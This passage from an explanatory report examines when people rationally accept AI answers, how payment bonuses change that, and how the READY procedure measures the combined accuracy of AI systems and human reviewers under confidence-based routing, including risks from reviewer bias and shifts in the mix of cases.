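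People may also follow the AI because thinking is work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can be rational for someone who knows exactly how reliable the AI is. Let h be the person's chance of being right, θ the AI's, w the reward for a right answer, l the penalty for a wrong one and e the cost of the effort of solving the problem. The person does best for themselves by accepting the AI's answer when

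θ ≥ h − e/(w + l)

Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1p. Someone with an 80% chance of being right should then accept any answer with at least a 63.3% chance. A bonus b for solving the problem correctly without accepting the AI's answer changes the rule to

θ ≥ h + (bh − e)/(w + l)

When b = e/h, the bonus exactly offsets the effort, and the person accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely to be right as their own.

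The researchers first released this work in 2025. They tested it with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its rough level of confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the photograph themselves. The maximum payment was the same for everyone.

| Payment | AI's answer accepted directly | Accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
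|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per right answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any photograph correctly | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving correctly when AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often, but part of the drop was pretence. Under the bonus for every photograph, people who chose to solve a problem often submitted the AI's answer anyway, and some said they did it for the money. The bonus tied to low confidence caused less of this pretence.

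The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker than the published p-value suggests. Holstein and colleagues report a one-point overall gain with a t-value of 5 (p < .001), but they also give the gain as 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally produce a t-value of about 0.5 with 60 people in each group. Their statistical weighting seems to count each person many times. Correcting for this would leave the 7-point gain on the most relevant photographs suggestive at best, but the fall in acceptance is large enough to remain significant. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and completed fewer photographs, so they gave roughly 15 right answers each, compared with 16 for the group without a bonus.

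Jain and colleagues found that rewarding overall accuracy didn't solve the problem. They offered to double raters' hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, but when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters. Withholding the verdicts worked better than offering the bonus.

### Measuring the review path

An organisation that uses routing needs to know how accurate the AI and its reviewers are together. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, propose a procedure called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) for measuring this. If the rule accepts a share c of cases, the combined accuracy is

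R = c × (accuracy of accepted answers) + (1 − c) × (accuracy after human review)

The organisation sets a target for R. It uses one set of cases to find the threshold that meets the target with the least review, then tests that threshold unchanged on another set. The threshold qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for R in this test reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems that answered questions about 750 patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The AUCs of the systems' stated confidence ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and were almost unrelated to the systems' accuracy. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy needed very different amounts of review to meet a target of 76%.

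| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated combined accuracy | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest review accuracy at which the rule qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

A third system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used just five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the selection rule was one that sent every case to a person.

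No clinician reviewed these cases. The researchers assumed that review would give the right answer 90% of the time. The last row of the table may be READY's most useful output, because it replaces that assumption with a minimum reviewer accuracy that someone can test. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters were right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of the routed ones. If clinicians were also right on about 71% of routed records, the rule for Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but the rule for GPT-5.4 would not. Chatrath and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure reviewers' accuracy, time and corrections directly.

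That measurement has to use the cases the rule actually sends, because the selection itself can affect reviewers. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested people on sets of routed cases in which one class was much more common than the other, and they were less accurate on the more common class. In an exploratory analysis, people who had given the same answer many times in a row were more likely to switch wrongly, which may be one reason. Changing the threshold can therefore change reviewers' accuracy as well as their workload.

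READY's result also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose an organisation uses Model B, accepts the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and sends the rest to reviewers who get 70% of them right. The mix can shift in two ways.

| | Share sent for review | Accuracy of accepted answers | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 30% | 95% | 87.5% |
| More questions that the model finds hard | 60% | 95% | 80% |
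| New questions that the model gets wrong with high confidence | 30% | 80% | 77% |

The organisation would notice the first shift because the reviewers' workload doubles. The second does more damage but might go unnoticed, because the reviewers' workload and accuracy stay the same. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems with this problem, which get feedback on whether the AI was right only for the cases they send to people.

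The random checks of high-confidence answers suggested earlier would expose the second shift. About 150 checks would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, and only a few dozen would give the same chance of detecting a fall to 80% accuracy. Reviewers should not see the AI's verdict before reaching their own, or the checks could miss the same errors as the routing rule.
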